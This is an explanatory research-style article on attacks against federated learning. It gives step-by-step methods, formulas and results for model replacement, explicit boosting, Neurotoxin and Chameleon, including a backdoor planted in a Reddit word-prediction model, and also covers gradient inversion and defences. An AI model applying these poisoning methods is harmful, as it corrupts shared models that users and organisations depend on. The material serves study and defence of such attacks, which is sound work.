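# Backdoor Attacks and Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning

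## How federated learning works and who can attack it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold, without collecting the data in one place. Each party, or client, which may be a phone, hospital or bank, trains the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results into one shared model. Google researchers introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016). They had in mind models for phone keyboards and photo apps, whose best training data are people's own messages and pictures. Google later used the method in its Gboard keyboard and Apple used it in the "Hey Siri" voice classifier, according to the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019).

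Clients keep their raw data, but two kinds of attack are still possible. In a backdoor attack, a client sends the server an update that plants a hidden behaviour in the shared model. In gradient inversion, someone who sees a client's update can sometimes reconstruct the data used to compute it.

### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. The server picks some of the clients (if they are phones, usually ones that are idle, charging and on wi-fi) and sends them the current model with instructions for training it. Each chosen client trains the model on its own data and returns an update. The server averages the updates that arrive in time, applies the average to the shared model and starts the next round.

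Write G(t) for the global model in round t, which is simply a long list of numbers, its parameters. There are n clients in all, of which the server chooses m for the round. Client i starts from G(t), trains, arrives at a local model L_i and sends back the difference L_i − G(t). The server then computes, in the notation of Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*,

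G(t+1) = G(t) + (η/n) Σ (L_i − G(t)),

where the sum runs over the m chosen clients. The global learning rate η sets how far the model moves. Take n = 100 and m = 10. With η = 1 the global model moves a tenth of the way towards the average of the ten local models. With η = n/m = 10 it moves the whole way: G(t) cancels out and the new global model is the plain average. Each client's difference enters with the weight η/n whatever the client did to produce it. (The original version by McMahan and colleagues gives more weight to clients with more training examples.)

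### Gradients, FedSGD and FedAvg

Each client trains its local model using gradients. A loss function measures how wrong the model is on an example, and the gradient gives, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The client subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters. Suppose a model with one parameter w predicts wx and has the loss (wx − y)². A client holds the example x = 3, y = 6, and w is currently 1. The prediction is 3, the gradient is 2x(wx − y) = −18, and a step with a learning rate of 0.01 raises w to 1.18, closer to the correct value of 2. In practice, clients average the gradient over a batch of examples before each step.

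In FedSGD, the simplest training rule, a client computes one gradient at the current global model and sends it. In FedAvg, a client takes many steps, often passing through its data several times, and sends only the net change. McMahan and colleagues proposed FedAvg because phones upload slowly, and they reported that it needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds. To test whether averaging separately trained networks works, they trained pairs of digit-recognition networks, each on its own 600 examples for 240 steps (20 passes in batches of 50). The average performed badly when the two networks started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg gives clients the same starting parameters by sending out one global model each round. Nearly a decade later, Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya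 and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, still called FedAvg the most widely used aggregation rule.

Training data is harder to recover from a FedAvg update than from a FedSGD update. A FedSGD update is a gradient computed at a model the server knows, while a FedAvg update is a sum of many gradients computed at intermediate models that the client never shares.

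### Different data, different federations

Much of the theory of distributed training assumes independent and identically distributed (IID) data, meaning that every client holds a random sample from the same pool. In practice, clients hold non-IID data. One hospital sees mostly heart patients, one phone holds a single teenager's data, and some clients have a hundred times more examples than others. Honest clients therefore send different updates. In the one-parameter example, a second client with x = 3, y = 3 would compute a gradient of exactly zero at w = 1 and report no change, while the first client would report a large one. A server that treats unusual updates as signs of attack will often penalize honest clients with unusual data.

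Federations vary greatly in size. Cross-device training uses phones or sensors. Avent and colleagues put the typical population at a million to ten billion devices, of which 50 to 5,000 take part in any one round, over 500 to 10,000 rounds. A given phone will probably take part at most once, and the server keeps no identifier to recognise it later. Five per cent or more of the chosen devices drop out mid-round. Cross-silo training joins 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals or insurers, that the server knows by name and that can take part in every round. A lone attacker among millions of phones may have little influence, but an attacker that is one of five hospitals supplies a fifth of every unweighted average.

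### What the server cannot see, and what an update carries

Backdoor attacks are possible because the server cannot see how a client made its update, and gradient inversion is possible because the client computes that update from private data.

The server receives a list of numbers, without the training examples or any record of the training run. Bagdasaryan and colleagues pointed out that existing frameworks did not verify that clients had trained correctly. A phone infected with malware can run different software and return any numbers the attacker chooses. Avent and colleagues suggested that cryptographic proofs, or hardware that certifies the phone's software, might one day let a client show that it had followed instructions. A client that trained correctly on false data would still pass such a check, which is perhaps why their example also has the phone certify that the images came from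 its own camera.

It was clear from the start that updates carry private data. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) gave a simple example in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*. A common kind of language model has at least one parameter for each word in its vocabulary, and the gradient for that parameter is non-zero only if the word occurs in the training text. Anyone who sees the gradient can therefore list the words the user typed from its non-zero entries. An update never contains more information than the data behind it and generally contains much less, but that can be enough to reveal private data. Yet Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues, in a survey that treats gradient leakage as a serious threat, still wrote in their introduction to federated learning that updates "do not reflect private or personal information about the users".

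### Secure aggregation

The averaging rule needs only the sum of the updates, so the server doesn't need to see individual updates. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum and nothing else. Suppose clients A, B and C hold the numbers 2, 5 and 3. Each pair agrees on a secret random mask: 7 for A and B, 4 for A and C, and 6 for B and C. In each pair, one client adds the mask to its number and the other subtracts it.

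- A sends 2 + 7 + 4 = 13.
- B sends 5 − 7 + 6 = 4.
- C sends 3 − 4 − 6 = −7.

The server receives 13, 4 and −7. They add up to 10, the same as 2 + 5 + 3, because each mask is added once and subtracted once. The real protocol does this for every parameter in the update, and its arithmetic wraps around at a large number R, as a clock does at twelve. With R = 100, C would send 93 instead of −7, and the total of 110 would wrap to 10. When the clients draw their masks evenly from the whole range, each masked number on its own looks completely random.

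The protocol also has to handle phones that drop out. If C vanishes before sending anything, the server holds 13 + 4 = 17 instead of 2 + 5 = 7, because the masks 4 and 6 are left over. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, had each client split the key behind its masks into shares and give one to each of the other clients, so that enough of the remaining clients can together rebuild a missing client's masks. But if C was only slow, or the server lied about C being gone, the server could combine the rebuilt masks with C's message of −7 and recover C's value of 3. To prevent this, each client also adds a private mask and splits the secret behind it among the others. For any one client, the others will help the server remove either the pairwise masks or the private mask, but not both.

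With 1,024 clients and about a million parameters, the protocol sent 1.73 times as much data as plain updates would. *DisAgg* (2026) still lists it as a canonical protocol, alongside a successor, SecAgg+, in which each client exchanges masks with only a few others. This change cuts the server's communication from order N² to order N log N for N clients.

Secure aggregation does not check what goes into the sum. Bonawitz and colleagues noted in 2017 that a malicious client could, for example, send double its real values, and left the problem to future work. The masks that protect clients' data also hide any manipulation by a dishonest client.

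### Differential privacy

The sum and the finished model still depend on everyone's data. Differential privacy (DP) limits that dependence. In *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017) added DP to FedAvg by clipping model updates and adding noise.

Clipping shortens any update longer than a limit S, so an update Δ of length ‖Δ‖ becomes Δ · min(1, S/‖Δ‖). If S is 15, an update of length 60 shrinks to a quarter of its size and one of length 10 stays as it is, so no client can shift the sum by more than 15. The server then adds random noise from a bell curve to the average, enough to mask the largest shift one client could cause. In one experiment with S = 15 and about 5,000 users per round, the noise on each parameter had a standard deviation of 0.003, which is 15/5,000, the most that one user could move the average. With more users per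 round, the server can add less noise for the same protection.

The guarantee takes the form of an inequality. Let d and d′ be two datasets that differ only in that one contains all the data of some person and the other contains none of it. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results (here S is no longer the clipping limit),

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ.

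ε limits how much one person's presence in the data can change the probability of any result. At ε = 0 it changes nothing, at ε = 1 a result can become about 2.7 times as likely, and at ε = 4.6 about a hundred times, so a smaller ε is safer. The other parameter, δ, is a tiny allowance for exceptions. ε is a worst-case upper bound, not the fraction of anyone's data that leaks. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, similarly describes DP as a technology that quantifies the privacy risk to people whose information appears in a dataset.

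The bound loosens as training goes on because each round releases a little more information. For a million users, a thousand of them sampled per round, and noise equal to the largest shift one user can cause, McMahan and colleagues calculated an ε of 1.17 after one round, 1.28 after a thousand and 8.13 after a million. Their bound covers each user's whole history, because a person may type the same password many times and hiding one occurrence would be useless. If the server adds the noise, clients must trust the server. Clients can instead add the noise themselves, which greatly reduces accuracy, or each can add a small amount and rely on secure aggregation so that the server sees only the noisy total.

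### Four kinds of attack

Attacks on federated learning differ in what the attacker can manipulate or see, and in whether they target the model's integrity or the clients' privacy.

| Attack | What the attacker controls or sees | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Controls a client's training data | Usually a less accurate global model |
| Model poisoning | Also controls the training procedure or the update | A less accurate global model, or a backdoor |
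| Backdoor | Controls the data alone, or the update as well | A chosen output on inputs with a certain feature, and normal behaviour on all others |
| Gradient inversion | Sees a gradient or update | The private data behind it |

The rows overlap because a backdoor is a goal and the two kinds of poisoning are ways to reach it. An attacker can plant a backdoor through data alone. In an example from Avent and colleagues, the attacker adds a small visual mark to training photos of green cars and labels them "bird". The model learns to connect the mark with birds, and afterwards misclassifies any green car that carries it. The trigger can also be a natural feature, so that the model misclassifies every green car without any added mark.

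Avent and colleagues count data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning, since poisoned data lead to a poisoned update, and they conjecture that model poisoning in general is strictly stronger. A client that can write any numbers into its update has more options than one that must produce the update by training. They also draw no sharp line between backdoors and general sabotage, because a backdoor whose trigger occurs in every input ruins the model.

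### Where the attacker sits

An attacker can hold one of four positions. A malicious client controls its own data and training, can alter its update before sending it, and can change tactics from round to round. It also knows every model parameter, because the server sends clients the full model. It does not control the averaging or the other clients.

A curious client follows the rules but studies what it receives. If it takes part in two successive rounds, it can subtract G(t) from G(t+1). By the averaging rule, the difference is the combined update of round t, from which the client can remove its own share. In a federation of two, this leaves the other party's update, even with secure aggregation.

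An honest-but-curious server also follows the protocol while trying to learn what it can. Without secure aggregation, it receives every client's update in every round, far more than any client sees. Much of the work on gradient inversion assumes this attacker. *Dealing Doubt* (Shi, Kotevska and colleagues, 2024), a survey that groups these attacks by type of attacker, argued that more dangerous attackers had received too little attention.

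A malicious server can break the rules by altering the model it sends out so that the returning updates expose more, sending different models to different clients, or filling a round with fake clients. Fake clients defeat secure aggregation because a server that controls all but one of the participants can subtract their updates from the sum to recover the remaining client's update. To stop a server from inventing clients at will, Bonawitz and colleagues required every client to record a signing key in a public registry, which a trusted party other than the server must run.

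## How one client can plant a backdoor in the shared model

### Why mislabelled data alone does little

The simplest backdoor attack changes only the training data, as in the example of the green cars labelled "bird". When one party trains a model on pooled data, this attack needs few examples. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier work in which about 50 poisoned samples made a deep network misclassify chosen inputs with high confidence.

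In federated learning, averaging dilutes the poisoned update and later training erases most of what is left. Suppose there are n = 100 clients, the global learning rate η is 1, and one parameter is 0.50 in the global model and 0.80 in the malicious client's backdoored model. The client returns the difference of 0.30, the server multiplies it by η/n = 1/100, and the parameter moves by 0.003. Even if the client took part repeatedly and aimed for 0.80 each time, it would close only 1% of the remaining gap per round, or about 63% of the original gap after 100 rounds. The honest clients also keep training on data without the backdoor, which pulls the parameter back. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, in which a network gradually loses a task that is no longer in its training data.

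Bhagoji and colleagues tested this attack on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing, with ten clients that all took part in every round. One client added 1,000 copies of a sandal image, labelled "sneaker", to its data. The global model did not learn the false label.

Poisoned data can still succeed if the attacker takes part in every round. In *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let one malicious client take part in 200 consecutive rounds, with ten clients per round. It trained on images with a small added patch and returned its update unchanged. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of inputs with the trigger that get the attacker's chosen output, averaged 99% on Fashion-MNIST and 86% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The attacker supplied one update in ten in both the sandal and patch experiments,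 so dilution cannot explain why only the patch worked. The reason is probably that the honest clients held thousands of correctly labelled sandals, which contradicted the false label, but no pictures with the patch. The patch attacker also had more rounds and started from a finished model. When it took part in only one round, like a phone that the server picks once, if ever, its ASR on CIFAR-10 was 1.7%.

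### Model replacement

A client can undo the dilution because it can work the averaging rule backwards. Bagdasaryan and colleagues called the method model replacement. The client starts from the global model G and trains a model X on a mixture of correct and mislabelled examples, so that X does its ordinary job well and also contains the backdoor. It then works out which local model L′ it should claim to have trained if the next global model is to be X. Putting X on the left of the averaging rule and separating the attacker's term from the others gives

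X = G + (η/n)(L′ − G) + (η/n) Σ (L_i − G),

where the sum now runs over the honest clients of the round. Multiplying by n/η and rearranging gives

L′ = G + (n/η)(X − G) − Σ (L_i − G).

The client knows G and X but not the honest updates in the last term. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argued that near convergence, when the model has almost stopped improving, it can leave that term out. Early in training all clients push the model towards the same common patterns, such as frequent words and simple shapes. Later, each honest update mostly reflects peculiarities of one client's data, and these deviations roughly cancel when the server adds them up. What remains is

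L′ ≈ G + (n/η)(X − G).

The client therefore multiplies its real change, X − G, by the scaling factor γ = n/η, which cancels the server's weight η/n. In the example γ is 100. The client claims a local value of 0.50 + 100 × 0.30 = 30.5, so it returns a change of 30. The server divides that by 100, and the parameter moves by the full 0.30, from 0.50 to 0.80. The same happens to every other parameter, so X becomes the global model after one round. An attack that needs only one round of malicious updates is called single-shot.

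The scaling factor γ depends only on the ratio n/η. If the server takes the plain average, with η = n/m, then γ equals m, the number of clients in the round. The attack does not otherwise depend on m, whereas data poisoning without scaling works much worse as m grows.

The original FedAvg rule weights clients by their number of examples. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) showed in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* that under this rule, the factor γ is the total number of examples in the round divided by η times the attacker's own number. With η = 1 and 30 clients that hold 100 examples each, γ is 30. A malicious client could also get a larger weight by overstating how much data it has, so Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave every client the same weight in *BackFed*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences.

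Two malicious clients in the same round must split one scaled update between them. If both returned 30 in the example, the parameter would overshoot to 1.10. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had such clients split the update, and Sun and colleagues assumed the same.

### Semantic triggers and pixel patterns

Bagdasaryan and colleagues call a trigger semantic if it is part of the input's content, like a car's green color or the opening words of a sentence. A semantic trigger may also be something only the attacker can supply, such as an unusual hat. They call a mark added to an image a pixel pattern. To use one, the attacker has to edit every image it wants the model to misclassify.

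*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* considers semantic triggers, which work on unedited images, strictly more powerful than triggers that must be edited into an image. Someone who can edit an image before the model receives it hardly needs a backdoor, because a small calculated change can turn the image into an adversarial example, which fools an unmodified model. In the paper's example of a semantic attack, a car's camera mistakes a certain advertisement for a stop sign. To get this effect with adversarial changes, the attacker would have to visibly alter hundreds of billboards. A backdoor would work in every car that uses the model, without further action by the attacker.

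Pixel patterns have an advantage that this comparison leaves out. Honest clients have no pictures with the pattern, so their training does not directly contradict the backdoor, but they may well have pictures of green cars. In the main experiments, Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave all pictures with the trigger feature to the attacker. They reported that the attack still works when honest clients hold similar pictures, but that the model forgets the backdoor sooner.

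For word prediction, the attacker also changes the loss function. A word predictor normally trains on long sequences, here 64 words, and the loss counts its errors at every position. The attacker wants only one prediction, for example that "pasta from Astoria is" continues with "delicious". It overwrites the end of ordinary sequences with the trigger sentence and computes the loss only at the last word. The varied text before the trigger teaches the model to respond to it in any context. Because no other prediction enters the loss, X stays close to G. This protects the model's general accuracy and keeps the change that the client then multiplies by γ small, which also makes the update harder to spot.

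### The 2018 experiments

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on image classification with CIFAR-10 and on word prediction with Reddit posts, treating each Reddit user as a client.

| | CIFAR-10 | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Clients in all | 100 | 83,293 |
| Clients per round | 10 | 100 |
| Model | ResNet18 image classifier, 2.7 million parameters | Two-layer LSTM language model, 10 million parameters |
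| Honest local training | 2 passes, learning rate 0.1 | 2 passes, learning rate 20 |
| Attacker's local training | 6 passes, learning rate 0.05, falling tenfold every 2 passes | 10 passes, learning rate 2 at the start |
| Global learning rate η | 1 | 800 |
| Scaling factor γ | 100 | 100 |

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, which the researchers divided unevenly among the clients. They tried three semantic backdoors, each meant to make the model classify certain cars as birds: green cars (30 images), cars with racing stripes (21) and cars in front of a vertically striped wall (12). The attacker put 20 backdoor images into each training batch of 64. The researchers kept three images of each kind out of training and measured the ASR, which they call backdoor accuracy, on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of these three. The test shows that the backdoor works on images outside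 the training set, but three photographs are too few to show how well it works on green cars in general.

One malicious update in one round raised the attack success rate to almost 100% on both tasks, without affecting accuracy on ordinary inputs. Training on poisoned data without scaling the update did not introduce the backdoor in a single round.

Afterwards the attack success rate gradually fell, at a pace that depended on the trigger. The striped wall worked better than the green cars, perhaps because green cars are more like the honest clients' data. On Reddit, a backdoor on the common phrase "like driving" faded sooner than most, though it still worked more than 20 rounds later.

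On CIFAR-10 the ASR dropped soon after the attack and then rose again without any further malicious update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's low learning rate, which produces a backdoored model close to G. Most of the models around it lack the backdoor, so the first honest updates move the global model out of the small backdoored region. Because the attack has already shifted the model in the backdoor's direction, further training often leads it to another backdoored model. Nguyen and colleagues later saw a similar recovery in a single-shot attack on CIFAR-10, where the ASR fell and then climbed back to nearly 70% after 100 rounds. On three other image datasets it sank towards zero. The Reddit model showed no such dip. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word, make up 94% of its parameters. A client changes only the embeddings of words in its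 own text, so few honest clients change those of a rare trigger sentence.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also varied the share of clients under the attacker's control and averaged the ASR over 100 rounds. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with a single client, 1% of the total, did as well as a data-poisoning attacker with 20%. On Reddit, 0.01% of the clients, or about eight users, was enough for an average ASR of 50%. With 100 clients per round, the server would pick one of those eight roughly once in 100 rounds.

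The paper's comparison of model replacement with data poisoning on Reddit is inconsistent. The introduction says data poisoning needs 400 malicious participants for the same effect, about 0.5% of the clients, but the results section says 2.5%, which would be about 2,080. Data poisoning therefore needed either 50 or 250 times as many clients as model replacement, a large difference either way.

A pixel-pattern backdoor also worked but needed more data. The attacker needed 20,000 correctly labelled images, because with fewer the model overfitted and classified most inputs as birds. That is two fifths of the training set, or the combined data of 40 average clients. With data poisoning alone, the ASR stayed at 10%, the share of real birds in the data. On the Reddit dataset, a single update could plant ten backdoors at once. Each reached an ASR of at least 90% immediately, and ordinary accuracy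 fell by less than one percentage point, but the attacker had to send a larger update.

A year later, Sun and colleagues found backdoors harder to plant. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round, and tried to make the model read the sevens written by 30 chosen people as ones. Unlike in the earlier experiments, honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted sevens. The attack worked with one attacker in every round, equivalent to 3.3% malicious clients. It worked less well with one attacker in every tenth round, and they concluded that success declines once fewer than 1% of clients are malicious. Adding more target writers also made the backdoor harder to plant. The gap between 1% here and 0.01% on Reddit probably has much to do with the trigger, because thousands of people write sevens but hardly anyone types "pasta from Astoria".

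Later tests confirm that scaling works. Nguyen and colleagues raised the ASR of a single-shot attack on CIFAR-10 from 1.7% to 99.8% by increasing γ from 1 to 100, and results on the other three datasets were nearly the same. Dao and colleagues measured an ASR of 99.4% on CIFAR-10 and 87.6% on handwritten characters for single-shot replacement against plain averaging. They also repeated the Reddit attack with the same number of clients and almost the same trigger sentence. After 200 rounds of attack, the ASR stayed above 95% for the 200 further rounds they ran. But their attacker controlled 10% of the clients, a thousand times the share that Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed for a 50% ASR, so the result does not show whether eight users would be enough.

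### A rival attack and a dispute

At about the same time, Bhagoji and colleagues developed another attack, called explicit boosting. The malicious client trains only on the inputs it wants misclassified and multiplies the resulting update by the inverse of its weight in the average, which is 10 if there are ten equally weighted clients. If the client also trains on ordinary data so that its update looks normal, it multiplies only the part that comes from the inputs it wants misclassified, whereas model replacement multiplies the whole update.

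In the main experiment, ten clients held IID shares of Fashion-MNIST, and one of them tried to make the global model classify a single picture of a sandal as a sneaker. After three rounds the model did so with high confidence, and it later reached good accuracy on other pictures. The attack also worked on census data, where the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

The client can improve the attack by estimating the honest updates instead of assuming that they cancel. It compares the global models it has received, subtracts its own contribution and assumes that the others will make the same combined change again. It then trains from the global model it expects. In the second round, this estimate raised the model's confidence in the false label from 0.63 to 0.82, but by the fourth round it made almost no difference. Subtracting the estimated honest change after training,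 as the exact formula for L′ suggests, weakened the attack and disturbed the training of the global model.

Each group criticised the other's method. Bhagoji and colleagues wrote that model replacement is ineffective before the model has converged. Bagdasaryan and colleagues described explicit boosting as a higher learning rate on the backdoor inputs, and argued that the attacker's learning rate should be lowered instead. They said that raising it causes catastrophic forgetting, so the attacker has to take part in every round to keep the backdoor in the model. They added that explicit boosting makes the model misclassify one randomly picked image, not a whole class of scenes, and does not converge on large networks.

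Explicit boosting can be loosely described as using a higher learning rate. If the client takes a single training step, multiplying the update by ten has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by ten. Over several steps, a higher rate changes the course of training, while a multiplier applied afterwards only scales the finished update. Model replacement also uses such a multiplier, a larger one in these experiments, and *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (Lachnit and Karame, 2025) even describes it as mimicking a higher learning rate. The main difference between the attacks is that model replacement multiplies the step to a complete model that already performs both the main task and the backdoor, while explicit boosting multiplies the step towards a false label.

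Bagdasaryan and colleagues have the better evidence on forgetting, because they stopped attacking after one round and the backdoor survived. Bhagoji and colleagues kept the attacker active throughout their ten-client experiment, so it doesn't show how long the false label would have lasted without the attacker. But a low learning rate has a drawback, as the temporary drop on CIFAR-10 shows. Bagdasaryan and colleagues acknowledged that a higher rate would prevent the drop, but at the risk of an update that differs conspicuously from the global model.

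Lachnit and Karame later examined the learning rates of both honest and malicious clients. Suppose the honest and malicious gradients point in exactly opposite directions, a share α of the clients is malicious, and their learning rate is β times the honest one. The averaged step then follows the malicious gradient only if αβ > 1 − α. With one malicious client in ten, β must exceed 9. In a small model they analysed, however, raising β helped the attacker less and less, and the honest clients' learning rate limited the attacker's success.

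They then ran four newer attacks on CIFAR-10 with 10% malicious clients. Raising the honest clients' learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 lowered the attacker's best ASR by 4 to 52 percentage points, depending on the attack. Ordinary accuracy was comparable at rates of 0.05 and 0.2. In two of the attacks, very high malicious learning rates made training break down and weakened the backdoor. These results support the warning against simply boosting the learning rate. They also show that an attack's published success depends partly on how the researchers set up the honest clients.

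### When the scaling factor is unknown or the model has not converged

The formula for γ requires n and η, which a client may not know. An attacker that sets γ too low replaces the model only in part. In the example, γ = 50 takes the parameter to 0.65 instead of 0.80. Partial replacement can be enough, because the model may give the attacker's output before every parameter has reached its target. In the word-prediction experiment, where full replacement needed γ = 100, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the ASR was high at smaller values too. Setting γ too high overshoots the target, and γ = 200 would take the parameter in the example to 1.10. In the word-prediction experiment, however, large factors did not ruin the model's ordinary accuracy.

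That tolerance does not hold everywhere. Lachnit and Karame blamed update scaling for the complete collapse of the global model in some runs of one newer attack on images. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggested that an attacker could search for the right factor by raising γ each round and measuring the ASR of each new global model. The server must pick the attacker's clients repeatedly for this to work, which is possible for a hospital in a small federation but generally not for the owner of a single phone.

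In *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*, Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026) argue that model replacement is highly effective but unrealistic because it typically requires privileged access and precise control over the aggregation. This overstates the requirements, since the attacker in the 2018 experiments controlled nothing on the server and needed only an approximate γ.

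The assumption that honest updates cancel matters more. Suppose nine honest clients each push the example parameter down by 0.2, as they might early in training. With η = 1, the server applies a hundredth of their total change of −1.8, so the parameter ends at 0.782, close to the target. But if the server takes the plain average, with η = 10, the attacker's factor falls to 10 and the honest clients' weight rises to a tenth, so the parameter ends at 0.62. The honest clients will also push the parameter down in the next two rounds.

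Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested how the timing of an attack affects one word-prediction backdoor over 10,000 rounds of training. Backdoors planted in the very early rounds tended to disappear quickly, while those planted after round 1,000 tended to last. Model replacement can therefore plant a backdoor before the model converges, but the backdoor usually fades in later rounds.

In *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020), Wu, Zhu and colleagues found that the honest deviations did not cancel during training in experiments where all clients took part in every round. They replaced the factor with a tuned number between 1 and the number of clients, and had to set it higher when the clients' data were more alike. A likely reason is that clients with similar data send similar updates, which add up instead of cancelling. If so, non-IID data would help the attacker.

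Most later experiments avoid the problem by starting the attack on a finished model. Dao and colleagues did so, as did Nguyen and colleagues, who warned that an attack from the first round can lower ordinary accuracy and keep the model from converging. A real client cannot choose its round, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues argued that deployed models often continue to train, which gives a malicious client many chances to be picked in late rounds. The number of chances depends on the size of the federation. If each round uses 1,000 of ten million phones, which Sun and colleagues considered realistic, an attacker would need about 10,000 phones to expect one to be picked in every round.

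## What makes a backdoor last, and what extra attackers add

A client that the server seldom picks cannot renew its backdoor every round, so the backdoor has to survive while honest clients go on training. Researchers measure this survival by the backdoor's lifespan, which *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) defined as the number of rounds after the last malicious update for which the ASR stays above a threshold, set at 50% in that paper. Under this wording, the count ends at the first round below the threshold, but the paper's formula counts to the last round above it, as does the formula in *Chameleon* (Dai and Li, 2023). The two counts agree when the ASR falls steadily but differ when it drops and then recovers, as it did for the backdoors of Bagdasaryan and colleagues on CIFAR-10.

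### Why honest updates erase a backdoor

Honest training can undo an attacker's change to a parameter that the ordinary task also uses. Zhang and colleagues explain that this can happen in any later round, so the backdoor is less likely to remain after each one. If each round had a 5% chance of undoing the change, the backdoor would more likely than not be gone after 14 rounds.

Dai and Li traced the forgetting to particular images. In a single round they replaced a CIFAR-10 model with one that classifies cars in front of a vertically striped wall as birds. The backdoor lasted much longer when they removed ordinary cars from the honest clients' data, and it faded sooner when they removed birds. Removing other classes made hardly any difference. Dai and Li call the cars interferers because they look like the poisoned images but have a different label, so training on them works against the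 backdoor. They call the birds facilitators because they have the label that the attacker chose, so training on them partly restores the backdoor.

The more of each training batch the attacker filled with copies of its seven poisoned images, the lower the ASR was and the sooner the backdoor faded. A model trained only on poisoned images never learns to tell them from ordinary cars, so the next update from an honest client with car images conflicts with the backdoor.

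### Parameters that honest clients rarely change

A small number of parameters account for most of the length of an honest gradient, and Neurotoxin keeps the backdoor away from them. The attacker computes the previous round's combined update from two successive global models and finds the k% of parameters that changed most. It then trains on its poisoned data, setting its gradient to zero on those parameters at every step.

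Suppose the previous round changed four parameters by 0.90, −0.02, 0.60 and 0.01, and the attacker's gradient is (0.3, 0.4, −0.2, 0.5). Masking the two parameters that changed most leaves (0, 0.4, 0, 0.5). Honest clients will probably keep changing the first and third parameters and barely change the other two, which now hold the backdoor. Real masks cover a much smaller share of the parameters. Neurotoxin lengthened the backdoor's lifespan only when k, the percentage of parameters masked, was small (1% in some of the tests), presumably because a larger mask blocks changes to parameters that the backdoor needs.

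Zhang and colleagues ran most of their tests on next-word prediction with Reddit posts and 8,000 clients, ten per round. One malicious client took part in each attack round, and the server shortened any update above a length limit. In one test, the ASR fell below 50% after 11 rounds without the mask and after 67 rounds with it. When the trigger was a single common word, whose embedding honest clients change in almost every round, the backdoor lasted 32 rounds without the mask and 122 with it. With 100 clients per round and 150 malicious updates among 300,000, it lasted 56 rounds without the mask and 154 with it.

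In tests on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues also measured how sharply the backdoor's loss curves around the attacked model. The loss was flatter with the mask, so later changes to the parameters should raise it less.

Later tests on images were less favourable for Neurotoxin. Dai and Li found that one CIFAR-100 backdoor lasted 112 rounds with Neurotoxin and 133 with an attack without the mask. In *SoK*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) found that their version of Neurotoxin did worse than a plain attacker, though they warn it may be less well tuned than the original. Dao and colleagues noted that the Neurotoxin experiments used the same data for poisoned training and for testing, which may overstate how well the backdoor works on new inputs.

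### Moving the poisoned images away from their neighbours

Chameleon, the attack of Dai and Li, is meant to weaken the interferers and strengthen the facilitators. The attacker trains the model in two stages. In the first, it trains only the encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. It uses a contrastive loss, which for image i is

ℓ_i = −(1/|S(i)|) Σ log [ exp(z_i · z_s / τ) / Σ exp(z_i · z_a / τ) ].

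Here z_i is the image's embedding, scaled to length 1, and S(i) is the set of other images with the same label. The outer sum runs over the images s in S(i), and the inner sum runs over all images a except i. The constant τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss is low when z_i is close to the embeddings of images with the same label and far from the rest. Since the attacker has labelled the car with the striped wall "bird", training moves its embedding towards the birds and away from the cars. In the second stage, the attacker freezes the encoder and trains only the final classifier.

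Dai and Li give extra weight β to images with the target label. When the trigger was a pixel pattern, the backdoor lasted longer as they raised β from 3 to 12. When the trigger was a car with racing stripes, it lasted longest at β = 4. Their explanation is that a striped car still looks like a car, so the model has trouble separating it from other cars, and pulling it harder towards birds, the target label, interferes with that separation.

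Dai and Li ran the attack with ten of 100 clients in each round and one malicious client in each attack round, against a server that limited the length of updates. With the striped wall as the trigger, Chameleon's lifespan was 1,106 rounds, against 283 for the best of three rival attacks. With racing stripes, it was 264 rounds against 70. The attack phase lasted 230 rounds for both triggers. The gain was smaller for some other triggers, and ranged from 1.2 to 4 times across all tests. Chameleon needs interferers and facilitators in the attacker's own data. A malicious client may have neither when clients' data are strongly non-IID, and for that case they assumed that the attacker can collect a small extra dataset.

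### Rare inputs

An attacker can avoid interferers altogether by choosing inputs that honest clients rarely hold. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) call these edge cases in *Attack of the Tails*. A set of labelled examples is a p-edge-case set if every input x in it has probability P(x) ≤ p among ordinary inputs, for some small p > 0. They exclude p = 0 because a server can more easily recognise inputs that never occur in ordinary data. Their examples include photographs of Southwest Airlines planes labelled "truck" and favourable tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos labelled negative.

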